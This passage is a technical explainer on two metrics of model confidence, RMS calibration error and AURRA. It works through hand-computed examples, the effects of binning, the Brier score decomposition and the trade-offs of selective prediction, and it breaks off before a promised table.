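# RMS calibration error and the area under the response-rate accuracy curve: what each metric shows and misses

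## What the two metrics measure and how they are computed

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error and the area under the response-rate accuracy curve (AURRA) both measure how far a model's confidence can be trusted. Confidence here means the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model assigns to its answer being right. RMS calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right. AURRA is the model's accuracy averaged over all response rates, from answering only the question it is most confident about to answering every question. Both are computed from the same graded answers, but they measure different properties, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

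### Reducing a task to pairs

Both metrics use only two numbers per question: a confidence $c$ and an outcome $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

An image classifier choosing among a thousand classes gives a probability to each class. The highest of these probabilities is the confidence, and each pair combines it with whether that class is correct. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, call the calibration error of these pairs the top-label calibration error. To show what these pairs leave out, they give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The pair includes only the 50%, though the patient may care most about the 10%.

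Free text has no fixed list of classes, so the evaluator has to choose a source of confidence and who grades the answers. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sources of confidence into four families. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. The others use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, or the spread of those answers after grouping them by meaning. Some of the resulting scores, such as entropies, can exceed 1. They can rank answers, which is all AURRA requires, but they must be converted to probabilities before calibration error is meaningful.

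*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, has 398 challenges. The model writes a proof and reports its confidence before any outside check, and a verifier then accepts or rejects the proof. Even a very long proof is thus reduced to a pair of numbers, such as (0.7, 0) for a rejected proof given with 0.7 confidence. A proof counts as right if the verifier accepts it, so the verifier's mistakes affect both metrics. Mistakes in judging also affect the metrics in the experiments of Xia and colleagues, where one language model both answered the questions and judged the answers.

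### RMS calibration error

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Of the answers at 0.8, four in five should be right, and likewise at every other level. Write $C$ for the confidence and $A$ for the outcome of a randomly drawn question. The RMS calibration error, also called the $\ell_2$ calibration error, is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(C - P(A = 1 \mid C)\big)^2\right]}.$$

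RMS calibration error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and can be at most 1. Replacing the squared gap with the absolute gap and dropping the root gives the expected calibration error (ECE). Papers use this name differently. Kumar and colleagues reserve "ECE" for the absolute version, while *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) uses ECE¹ for absolute gaps and ECE² for squared ones, where the E stands for "empirical". It helps to check which version each published figure uses before comparing them.

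The trouble with the formula is the term $P(A = 1 \mid C)$. If a model gives the confidence 0.8312 exactly once in a test, the fraction right at that level is either 0 or 1, and neither says much about the long run. Kumar and colleagues point out that for a model with a continuous range of outputs the term is impossible to estimate without assuming that it varies smoothly, an assumption nobody can verify in practice. The usual way round this is to pool answers with similar confidence into groups called bins:

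1. Sort the answers by confidence.
2. Cut the sorted list into bins.
3. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy.
4. Take the difference between the two and square it.
5. Average the squares over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.
6. Take the square root.

In symbols, with $n$ answers and bins $B_1, \dots, B_b$,

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big(\text{accuracy}(B_j) - \text{mean confidence}(B_j)\big)^2}.$$

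This is the plug-in estimate: it puts the observed bin averages where the true ones belong and makes no correction for chance.

The bins in step 2 can have equal widths or equal counts. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. If a model gives nearly all its answers a confidence above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put nearly all of them in one bin, but equal-count bins still separate the answers at 0.92 from those at 0.99. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, define the metric under the name "RMS calibration error" and estimate it with equal-count bins, which they call adaptive. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on training image classifiers, follows them with bins of 100 predictions each, and contrasts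 this with other work that uses 15 bins of uniform width. The number of bins also matters, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside one bin cancel, so using too few bins can hide real error.

### AURRA

In selective prediction, a model answers some questions and abstains on the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a pair of functions, one that produces the answer and one that decides whether to release it. The second function is usually a threshold on confidence. Xia and colleagues describe a version for language models in which the user sees "I do not know" whenever confidence falls below the threshold.

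The response rate, or coverage, is the fraction of questions answered. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises it. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) plots accuracy against response rate and calls the result the response-rate accuracy curve. At 10%, the curve shows the accuracy on the tenth of the questions where the model is most confident, and at 100% it shows the ordinary accuracy on the whole test. If confidence helps predict which answers are correct, the curve is high on the left and falls towards the ordinary accuracy on the right.

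The curve does not always have that shape. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Xia and colleagues found that the best confidence scores gave a model perfect accuracy on the 20% of answers with the highest confidence. With another score, computed from the same model's internal states, accuracy fell as the model began to abstain.

AURRA is the area under this curve. Sort the answers from most to least confident, let $a_{(i)}$ be the outcome of the $i$-th, and average the accuracy of the top $k$ over all $k$:

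$$\text{AURRA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_{(i)} \right).$$

The confidences appear nowhere in this expression except through the order they impose.

The average gives more weight to confident answers, though, because the most confident answer is part of every top $k$, while the least confident one is included only when $k$ covers all the answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) shows this for the closely related area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) by rewriting it as an average loss in which each point has its own weight. On a long test, an answer a fraction $r$ of the way down the list counts toward the accuracy at every response rate $s$ above $r$, with a share proportional to $1/s$. Integrating $1/s$ from $r$ to 1 gives the answer's weight, $\ln(1/r)$. The most confident tenth of the answers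 therefore carries about 33% of the total weight and the least confident half about 15%, so a few confident mistakes can lower the area a lot.

AURRA is also called AURAC or AUARC. Xia and colleagues use AUARC, short for the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, and credit it to a 2009 paper by Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar. AURC is the area under a curve that plots risk instead of accuracy. When risk means the error rate, AURC and AURRA add up to 1, so a low AURC is equivalent to a high AURRA. The integrals in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025), which reports both metrics, show this relationship.

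Methods of computing the area also differ slightly. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) plots accuracy against the rejection rate and joins the points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule), whereas the formula above takes a plain mean. If the curve stays flat to the left of its first point, the two results differ by at most $1/(2n)$, which is 0.0005 on a test of a thousand questions but visible on a very short test.

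### Six answers by hand

Suppose a model answers six questions, with these results:

| Rank $k$ | Confidence | Outcome | Accuracy of the top $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | right | 1/1 = 1.000 |
| 2 | .90 | right | 2/2 = 1.000 |
| 3 | .80 | wrong | 2/3 = .667 |
| 4 | .60 | right | 3/4 = .750 |
| 5 | .50 | wrong | 3/5 = .600 |
| 6 | .40 | wrong | 3/6 = .500 |

The last column is the response-rate accuracy curve, and its mean, 4.517 / 6 = .753, is the AURRA. (The trapezoid rule, with the curve extended flat to the left, gives .794.) With three right answers out of six, the highest possible AURRA is .808, which requires all three to be ranked first. The AURRA here is lower only because the wrong answer at .80 ranks above the right one at .60.

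We first compute the RMS calibration error with two equal-count bins. The upper bin holds confidences of .95, .90 and .80, which average .883, and its accuracy is .667, so the gap is .217. The lower bin holds .60, .50 and .40, which average .500, and its accuracy is .333, so the gap is .167. The squared gaps are .0469 and .0278, which average .0374, and the square root of that average gives a calibration error of .193.

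With three bins of two answers each, the mean confidences are .925, .700 and .450, and the accuracies are 1, .5 and 0. The gaps are .075, .200 and .450, so the RMS calibration error is .288, about 50% higher than with two bins, even though the data are the same. The error rises because the correct answer at .60 is now in the middle bin. With two bins, it shared the bottom bin with the wrong answers at .50 and .40 and offset some of their overconfidence.

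With two equal-width bins, split at .5, the RMS calibration error is .265 if the answer with a confidence of exactly .50 goes in the lower bin and .213 if it goes in the upper bin. With six bins of one answer each, the error is .451.

Each of these values is only an estimate of the model's calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model would get both the .50 and the .40 answer wrong 30% of the time (.5 × .6), so the large gap in the bottom bin could easily be due to chance, and six answers are too few to tell. Real tests have hundreds or thousands of answers, which makes the estimate more reliable, but it still depends on the choice of bins. AURRA doesn't use bins, but it also varies by chance from one sample of questions to the next.

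### Where the metrics come from

Calibration error comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had long scored probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split that score into three terms: uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes them out:

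$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each forecast value and the frequency of rain when the forecaster issued it. When bin averages replace single forecast values, reliability equals the square of the binned RMS calibration error. Resolution measures how far those frequencies spread around the overall frequency of rain, and uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency.

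For the six answers with three bins, the terms give .083 − .167 + .250 = .166, but the Brier score computed directly from the six confidences is .204. Stephenson and colleagues pointed out this mismatch in 2008. Siegert explains that the bin averages are in effect a new set of forecasts with their own score, so the terms need not add up to the score of the original forecasts.

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster well-calibrated if it rains on a fraction $x$ of the days with forecast $x$, for every $x$ the forecaster uses. Someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day meets this definition but is, in their words, "clearly useless as a forecaster". They therefore add a second criterion, refinement. Roughly, of two well-calibrated forecasters, the more refined one gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

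Reporting .50 for all six answers would have improved the model's calibration error but lowered its AURRA. The calibration error would have been zero, since half the answers are right. But equal confidences don't rank the answers, so AURRA with random tie-breaking would have averaged .500, well below .753.

AURRA comes from work on machines that may decline to answer. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces this "reject option" to two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The later one, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes an optimum rule for rejection in pattern recognition and a general relation between error and rejection rates. In the simplest form of such a rule, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of $d$. Answering with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected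 penalty of $1 - p$, so the model should answer whenever $p$ is at least $1 - d$. With $d = .15$ the threshold is .85, and the model above would answer two questions out of six.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares this cost-based model with two others that need no rejection cost. The bounded-improvement model maximises coverage while capping the error rate among released answers, and the bounded-coverage model minimises error while keeping coverage above a fixed minimum. A threshold of $1 - d$ uses confidence as a probability, so it works poorly if the model is miscalibrated. A rule such as "answer the surest half" uses only the order of the confidence scores. El-Yaniv and Wiener named the field "selective classification" in 2010 and, as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts, asked as its basic question how much coverage one must give up to reach a target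 accuracy. AURRA averages accuracy over all coverage levels.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* uses both metrics in its appendix. The paper introduces ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs selected because standard image classifiers get them wrong. To test how reliable classifiers' confidence is on such images, Hendrycks and colleagues used the $\ell_2$ calibration error, citing Kumar and colleagues, and AURRA. They chose the calibration error because answers given with 60% confidence should be right 60% of the time. They chose AURRA because a classifier that has to abstain on 90% of a test should be highly accurate on the 10% it answers, and they computed it using the highest class probability as the confidence. Researchers have since applied the calibration metric to language models that state their own confidence as a number. TCSAlgBench, for example, takes its RMS formula from Humanity's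 Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-level questions.

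## Four ways of stating confidence on the same thousand questions

Suppose a model answers a thousand questions, half easy and half hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, which is 450 + 150 = 600 right answers, or 60% accuracy. If we keep the answers fixed and change only the model's stated confidence, any difference in RMS calibration error or AURRA comes from the confidence alone. The effect of confidence is rarely this easy to isolate when comparing real models, because they differ in accuracy too.

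Four scorers each assign a confidence to every answer. Scorer A gives every answer .60, the overall accuracy. B gives .99 on easy questions and .80 on hard ones. C gives .90 on easy questions and .30 on hard ones, matching the true accuracy of each group. D gives .55 on easy questions and .65 on hard ones, so it is wrongly more confident on the hard ones. The example ignores sampling noise, so any random subset of answers counts as exactly 90% right if drawn from the easy questions and exactly 30% right if drawn from the hard ones.

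| Scorer | Confidence on easy | Confidence on hard | RMS calibration error | AURRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .60 | .60 | 0 | .600 |
| B | .99 | .80 | .359 | .808 |
| C | .90 | .30 | 0 | .808 |
| D | .55 | .65 | .350 | .392 |

### Deriving the numbers

No scorer uses more than two confidence values, so each value can have its own bin. A has one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both .60. C has two bins, and confidence equals accuracy in each, so A and C both have an error of 0. B is .09 too high on the easy questions and .50 too high on the hard ones. The squares are .0081 and .2500, and their mean is .129, so B's error is the square root of that, .359. Almost all of it comes from the hard half. D is .35 too low on the easy questions and .35 too high on the hard ones, so its error is .350.

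D's estimated error is .350 only if its two confidence values, .55 and .65, fall in separate bins. With four or fewer equal-width bins, they fall in the same bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both .60, so the estimated error drops to 0.

For AURRA, let $s$ be the response rate. With ties broken at random, A's accuracy is .60 at every $s$. B and C both put the easy questions first. Up to $s = .5$ they release only easy answers, with an accuracy of .9. Beyond that they release all the easy answers and some hard ones, and the accuracy is

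$$\frac{.5 \times .9 + (s - .5) \times .3}{s} = .3 + \frac{.3}{s},$$

which falls from .9 at half the questions to .6 at all of them. The area under the curve is

$$\int_0^{.5} .9\,ds + \int_{.5}^{1} \left(.3 + \frac{.3}{s}\right) ds = .45 + .15 + .3 \ln 2 = .808.$$

With D, the hard questions come first. Accuracy is .3 up to $s = .5$ and $.9 - .3/s$ after that, so the area is $.15 + .45 - .3 \ln 2 = .392$.

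A perfect scorer would raise the area on these answers from .808 to .906. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with that of such an oracle, which releases every right answer before any wrong one. With 600 right answers, the oracle has an accuracy of 1 up to a response rate of .6 and $.6/s$ at any higher response rate $s$, so its area is $.6 + .6 \ln(1/.6) = .906$. To match it, a scorer would have to identify the fifty easy questions the model got wrong. If the easy questions can't be distinguished from one another, no scorer can beat .808.

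Rabanser and Papernot separate this kind of unavoidable shortfall from what they call ranking error, the accuracy lost at a given response rate by choosing the wrong answers to release. B and C have no ranking error because they release answers in order of their true chance of being right. At a response rate of one half, A's ranking error is .9 − .6 = .3 and D's is .9 − .3 = .6.

### Ties on one metric, gaps on the other

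A and C tie on calibration error, but only C's confidence helps decide which questions to answer. If a user wants half the questions answered, C gets 90% of them right and A gets 60%, because A can only pick at random. A is like DeGroot and Fienberg's forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. Nearly constant confidence also occurs in practice, for instance in OpenAI reasoning models on Humanity's Last Exam and the GSM8K mathematics problems.

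*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) measured the value of sorting answers in a classifier for virus particles used in gene therapy. Recalibrating the classifier's probabilities raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.5%. Passing the 34.5% of cases with the lowest reliability scores to human reviewers cut the error rate among the remaining cases from 16.8% to 6.9%. Calibration doesn't aim to raise accuracy, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. The error rate fell for the same reason that C has an advantage over A, which is that some answers were more likely to be wrong than others and the scores could separate out many of them.

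D has a slightly lower RMS calibration error than B, .350 against .359, so anyone choosing between them by that metric would choose D. On AURRA, however, B is at the top and D at the bottom. At a response rate of one half, 90% of B's answers are right, against 30% of D's. RMS calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which discards their direction, so it cannot distinguish a scorer that is overconfident everywhere from one that is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

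B and C have the same AURRA, although their calibration errors are .359 and 0, because AURRA uses the confidences only to rank the answers. Replacing every confidence $c$ with $g(c)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, preserves that ranking, including ties. The top $k$ answers therefore stay the same for every $k$, and so do the accuracy at every response rate and the area under the curve. Rabanser and Papernot put this in terms of thresholds, noting that at a fixed coverage the threshold changes but the set of accepted answers does not.

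AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, has the same property. It is .81 for both B and C, .50 for A and .19 for D.

A straight line through the points (.80, .30) and (.99, .90) is one such function, and it turns B into C. Rescaling can therefore correct B's confidences but not D's, because an increasing function can't map .55 to .90 and .65 to .30. The non-decreasing function that brings D closest to the true accuracies maps both groups to .60, which turns D into A.

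The function has to be strictly increasing because a flat stretch creates ties. At the extreme, a function that maps every confidence to .60 turns C into A and lowers AURRA from .808 to .600. Histogram binning, a recalibration method that gives every score in a bin the same value, creates ties on a smaller scale. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective prediction for that reason. Temperature scaling, another common method, adjusts all of a classifier's class scores at once and can change how inputs rank by their highest probability. In a numerical example in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), it changes two inputs' confidences from .576 and .512 to .411 and .428, which reverses their order.

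### When each failure costs something

How much any of this matters depends on what someone does with the confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a way of grading tests that makes the stakes explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold that the instructions announce in advance. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

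$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. For $t = .75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose each scorer uses its own confidence without adjustment, answering above .75 and abstaining below. B answers all thousand questions and ends with 600 − 3 × 400 = −600 points, or −.60 per question. C answers only the easy half and earns 450 − 3 × 50 = 300 points, or +.30 per question. A and D never reach .75, so they abstain on every question and earn 0. B finishes last even though it ranks the answers as well as possible, and one of the scorers ahead of it ranks them backwards.

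A different penalty changes who suffers. The table gives the average points per question when each scorer acts on its stated confidence.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | +.20 | +.20 | +.40 | +.20 |
| 1.6 | .62 | 0 | −.04 | +.37 | −.41 |
| 3 | .75 | 0 | −.60 | +.30 | 0 |
| 5 | .83 | 0 | +.20 | +.20 | 0 |

D performs worst at a penalty of 1.6, where the threshold falls between its two confidence values, so it answers the hard questions and abstains on the easy ones. B recovers fully at a penalty of 5, because the threshold is now above .80 and B abstains on the hard half, as C does.

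A stated confidence leads to a bad decision only when the threshold lies between it and the group's true accuracy. B therefore leads to bad decisions at thresholds from .30 to .80 on the hard questions and from .90 to .99 on the easy ones. At all other thresholds, it leads to the same decisions as C. A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence of .60 is .30 away from each group's accuracy, so it leads to bad decisions about one group or the other at every threshold between .30 and .90.

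Anyone with labelled data could also easily fix B's loss at a penalty of 3. Trying a few cut-offs would show that answers at .99 earn points and answers at .80 lose them. With a cut-off of .90, for example, B earns +.30, the same as C. Tuning the cut-off doesn't help A, which can only answer everything or nothing and earns 0 or less either way at this penalty. It doesn't help D either, because any cut-off that lets the easy questions through also lets the hard ones through.

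*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes AUROC as less interpretable than calibration and less useful for deployment. That seems right for a user who reads ".80" and acts on it, but wrong for an operator who sets the cut-off on labelled data, because for that operator B is as good as C and A is useless.

But if the penalty changes enough, the operator has to tune B again, while C's numbers can be used to make the right decision at any penalty without retuning. A rule that fixes the response rate is even more fragile. If the operator tells B to answer the half of the questions it is most confident about, and the mix then shifts to 200 easy and 800 hard questions, that half will include 300 hard ones. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 54%, and at a penalty of 3 the average score drops from +.30 to −.42.

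Most tests of language models would show none of these differences. With no penalty for wrong answers, all four scorers do best by answering every question, and each gets .60. C would fall to .45 if it abstained on the hard questions. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) repeats their argument that such grading rewards bluffing.

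In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) worked out the general version of this dependence for models that sort cases into two classes. They assume that the relative cost of the two kinds of error is equally likely to take any value, and that the user learns it before setting the threshold. If the user trusts the scores and sets the threshold equal to the relative cost, the expected loss is the Brier score. If the user instead uses the scores only to rank cases, and matches the share predicted positive to the relative cost, the expected loss depends on AUROC.

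Their opening example has the same structure as the comparison of B with A. A naive Bayes model has a better AUROC than a decision tree, .79 against .67, but a worse Brier score, .33 against .24 (lower is better). If the user takes the scores at face value, the expected loss is .328 for naive Bayes and .231 for the tree. If the user sets thresholds by rank, it is .188 for naive Bayes and .248 for the tree. Naive Bayes therefore has the lowest of the four losses despite its worse Brier score, but only when the user ignores the scores' actual values.

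AURRA also fits a user who ranks answers by confidence, but this user starts from a response rate instead of a cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected error rate when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. By the same reasoning, C's AURRA of .808 is the accuracy its user can expect if every response rate is equally likely.

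### Could one score replace both?

The obvious candidate is the Brier score from weather forecasting. Take a group of answers with stated confidence $p$ and accuracy $q$. A fraction $q$ of them are right and contribute $(1-p)^2$ each, and the rest contribute $p^2$ each. The average is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the squared calibration gap. The term $q(1-q)$ is the variance of the outcomes inside the group, which doesn't depend on the confidence assigned to the group. Averaging both terms over groups, weighted by size, gives the form in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021), where the Brier score is the squared RMS calibration error plus the remaining uncertainty, also known as refinement loss. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces this split to Sanders in 1963 and credits DeGroot and Fienberg with extending it to other scores of the same family.

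All of A's answers form one group with accuracy .60, so its remaining uncertainty is .6 × .4 = .240. The other three scorers separate the easy questions from the hard ones, so their remaining uncertainty is the average of the two groups' variances, .9 × .1 = .09 and .3 × .7 = .21, which is .150.

| Scorer | Squared calibration error | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | .240 | .240 |
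| B | .129 | .150 | .279 |
| C | 0 | .150 | .150 |
| D | .123 | .150 | .273 |

In Murphy's three-part version, the uncertainty is .240 for all four scorers, and the resolution is 0 for A and .090 for the others.

There is a good case for using the Brier score alone. It is a proper score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. Only the term $(p-q)^2$ depends on the stated confidence $p$, and it is zero when $p$ equals the true probability $q$. Constant confidence no longer gets a perfect score, since A scores .090 higher (worse) than C because it gives both groups the same confidence. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, also argues that minimising the Brier score encourages both calibration and discrimination.

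The score also has a meaning in terms of costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, let one kind of error cost $c$ and the other $1 - c$. Applied to abstention, releasing a wrong answer costs $c$ and withholding a right one costs $1 - c$, so a user who trusts the confidence releases every answer above $c$. For a group with true accuracy $q$, releasing an answer instead of withholding it changes the expected cost by

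$$c(1-q) - (1-c)q = c - q.$$

If the scorer overstates the confidence as $p$, the user wrongly releases the group at every $c$ between $q$ and $p$. Adding up the excess $c - q$ over that range gives $(p-q)^2/2$, the area of a triangle, and understating the confidence gives the same area. The squared calibration error is therefore twice the average cost of acting on wrong numbers when every $c$ is equally likely. The same holds for the whole Brier score: A's .240 corresponds to an average cost of .120. (The theorem in Flores and colleagues omits the factor of 2, which affects no ranking.)

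The assumption that every $c$ is equally likely has also been criticized. In 2017, Assel and co-authors objected that the Brier score gives weight to cost ratios that no clinician would consider plausible. Flores and colleagues discuss this critique and respond with a bounded Brier score, which averages only over a plausible range of $c$. The choice of range can reverse the ranking of A and B. Over the full range A scores better, mainly because B answers the hard questions at thresholds between .60 and .80, where A abstains on everything. If the threshold is certain to be between .80 and .90, which means a penalty of 4 to 9 points for a wrong answer, the average cost is .065 for B and C and .090 for A and D.

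Even when the full range is appropriate, the Brier score's ranking can mislead. It places the scorers in the order C, A, D, B, but an operator with labelled data would prefer B to A or D, as the payoffs at a penalty of 3 showed. The totals of .240 and .279 also don't show that A needs new information about which questions are hard, while B needs only rescaling.

Brier scores are also hard to compare between models that differ in accuracy. PredictaBoard points out that a forecaster who always gives the base rate $q$ gets a Brier score of $q(1-q)$, so this baseline changes with accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of .95 scores .0475, less than a third of C's .150, even though its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust.

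Publishing the two parts separately deals with some of this. Kumar and colleagues mention a related compromise, minimising the Brier score subject to a limit on calibration error. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows what can go wrong when researchers look at calibration error alone. Gupta and Ramdas had reported in 2022 that a version of histogram binning, applied to each class separately without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, gave the best calibration error in their comparison of image classifiers. Resin reran the comparison on the predictions of seven models. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the method lowered the miscalibration part of the Brier score from .039 to .003 (in hundredths). But the Brier score rose from .327 to .865, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, because changing each class separately can change which class has the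 highest probability.

The split depends on the definition of calibration used. When Resin required the whole set of class probabilities to be right, not just each class by itself, much of the method's deficit counted as miscalibration instead.

The remaining uncertainty, or refinement, is also no substitute for AURRA. It is .150 for B, C and D, although D's order is backwards. *Calibeating* (2022) explains that refinement is the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the groups could reach, and a relabelling can reverse their order. Refinement therefore measures how well a scorer separates the groups, regardless of which it ranks highest. A user who releases D's most confident answers first gets the hard questions, and of D's three numbers (.150, .350 and an AURRA of .392), only the AURRA shows this.

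## Image classifiers measured with different numbers of bins

The six answers worked by hand gave RMS calibration errors from .193 to .451, depending only on the bins. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the bins still matter with thousands of answers. They used VGG16, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where it gets 64.3% right. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve from the classifier's scores to probabilities. They then used another 5,000 images to set the boundaries of equal-count bins and measured the calibration error on the remaining 25,000.

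With 15 bins, a common choice, the measured error was about .02. It rose with finer bins, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the real error is at least twice as high. The rise was statistically significant, judging by 90% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples (repeated draws from the same images, with replacement). On ImageNet, absolute gaps gave the same pattern with both equal-count and equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, squared gaps gave a similar result, but the error bars for absolute gaps were too wide to show whether the error rose. That test had only 8,000 images, and the classifier was 93.1% accurate, so there was a smaller error to detect.

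The number of bins matters because wide bins hide real error, while bins with few answers add error that isn't there.

### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of .72 and are right 82% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of .78 and are right 68% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both .75, so it adds nothing to the measured calibration error. But confidence and accuracy differ by .10 in each half. Splitting the bin at .75 would reveal the whole error.

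On an infinitely large test set, where every bin average is exact, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. Kumar and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality. A bin's gap is the average of the gaps inside it, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Binning lowers the squared error within each bin by the variance of the gaps there. A model that is overconfident by .10 at every confidence level therefore has the same measured error with or without binning, even with a single bin, while binning can greatly understate the error of a model whose gaps change sign. The same argument shows that splitting bins never lowers the measured error on an infinite test set.

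Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least .49. It works for any bins chosen in advance and any model whose confidence covers the range from 0 to 1 continuously, without repeating a value:

1. Choose the inputs so that the confidences are spread evenly between .49 and .51.
2. For each bin that contains some of these confidences, find their mean, $p$.
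3. Make the answers at the lowest fraction $p$ of the confidences in that bin always right, and the others always wrong.

Each bin then has accuracy $p$, equal to its mean confidence, so every binned gap is 0. But the answers at any single confidence are either all right or all wrong, while the model's confidence is about one half, so the true gap is at least .49 at every confidence.

A real classifier is unlikely to behave like this, because its accuracy would have to drop from 100% to 0% between two almost identical confidences. But the example shows that without the smoothness assumption, a low binned error doesn't guarantee a low true calibration error.

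Changing the model can also prevent errors from cancelling within a bin. Kumar and colleagues propose a scaling-binning calibrator, which fits a smooth curve as Platt scaling does, then replaces all the confidences in a bin with the curve's average value there. The model then has only one confidence per bin, so the error at each confidence can be measured separately. With 1,000 images for recalibration and 100 bins, the method's calibration error on ImageNet was nearly five times lower than that of histogram binning. Both methods, however, create ties between images in the same bin.

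### Gaps that come from chance

Consider a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of $m$ answers, all with confidence $p$. Each outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, the same term as in the split of the Brier score. The bin's accuracy is the mean of $m$ independent outcomes, which has the same expected value, $p$, but a variance $m$ times smaller. Because the expected accuracy equals the confidence, this variance is also the expected squared gap:

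$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{accuracy} - p)^2\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}.$$

The true gap is 0, but the observed accuracy is usually a little above or below $p$. Squaring makes both kinds of deviation positive, so they can't cancel when the plug-in estimate averages over bins.

With $m = 100$ and $p = .5$, the expected squared gap is .0025, which gives an apparent RMS error of 5 points. The error is 4 points at $p = .8$, about 2 at $p = .95$, and about 1 at $p = .99$. Because of this chance error, a model with confidences near .95 will look better calibrated than one with confidences near .5 even if both are perfectly calibrated.

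A longer test lowers the chance level of RMS calibration error only if the number of answers per bin grows. Some published code fixes that number at 100, so a test of 1,000 answers has ten bins and a test of 100,000 has a thousand. The estimate varies less on the longer test, but for a perfectly calibrated classifier at $p = .5$ it settles at .05 rather than 0.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give an exact value for a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $K$ equal-width bins and $n$ answers, the expected squared error is very close to $K/(6n)$ when $n$ is much larger than $K$. The 1/6 is the average of $p(1-p)$ over that range. With $K = n/20$, or twenty answers per bin on average, this gives an RMS error of about .09 however long the test is. They also prove that for any model, the expected plug-in estimate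 differs from the true binned value by at most $K/n$. (Their formulas omit the final square root, so what they call $\ell_2$-ECE is the square of the RMS calibration error. An RMS error of .20 is .04 in their units.)

If a miscalibrated model has a true gap of $g$ and a true accuracy of $q$, chance raises the expected squared gap from $g^2$ to $g^2 + q(1-q)/m$. The table shows the square root of this expected value for a model that is right 10% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence.

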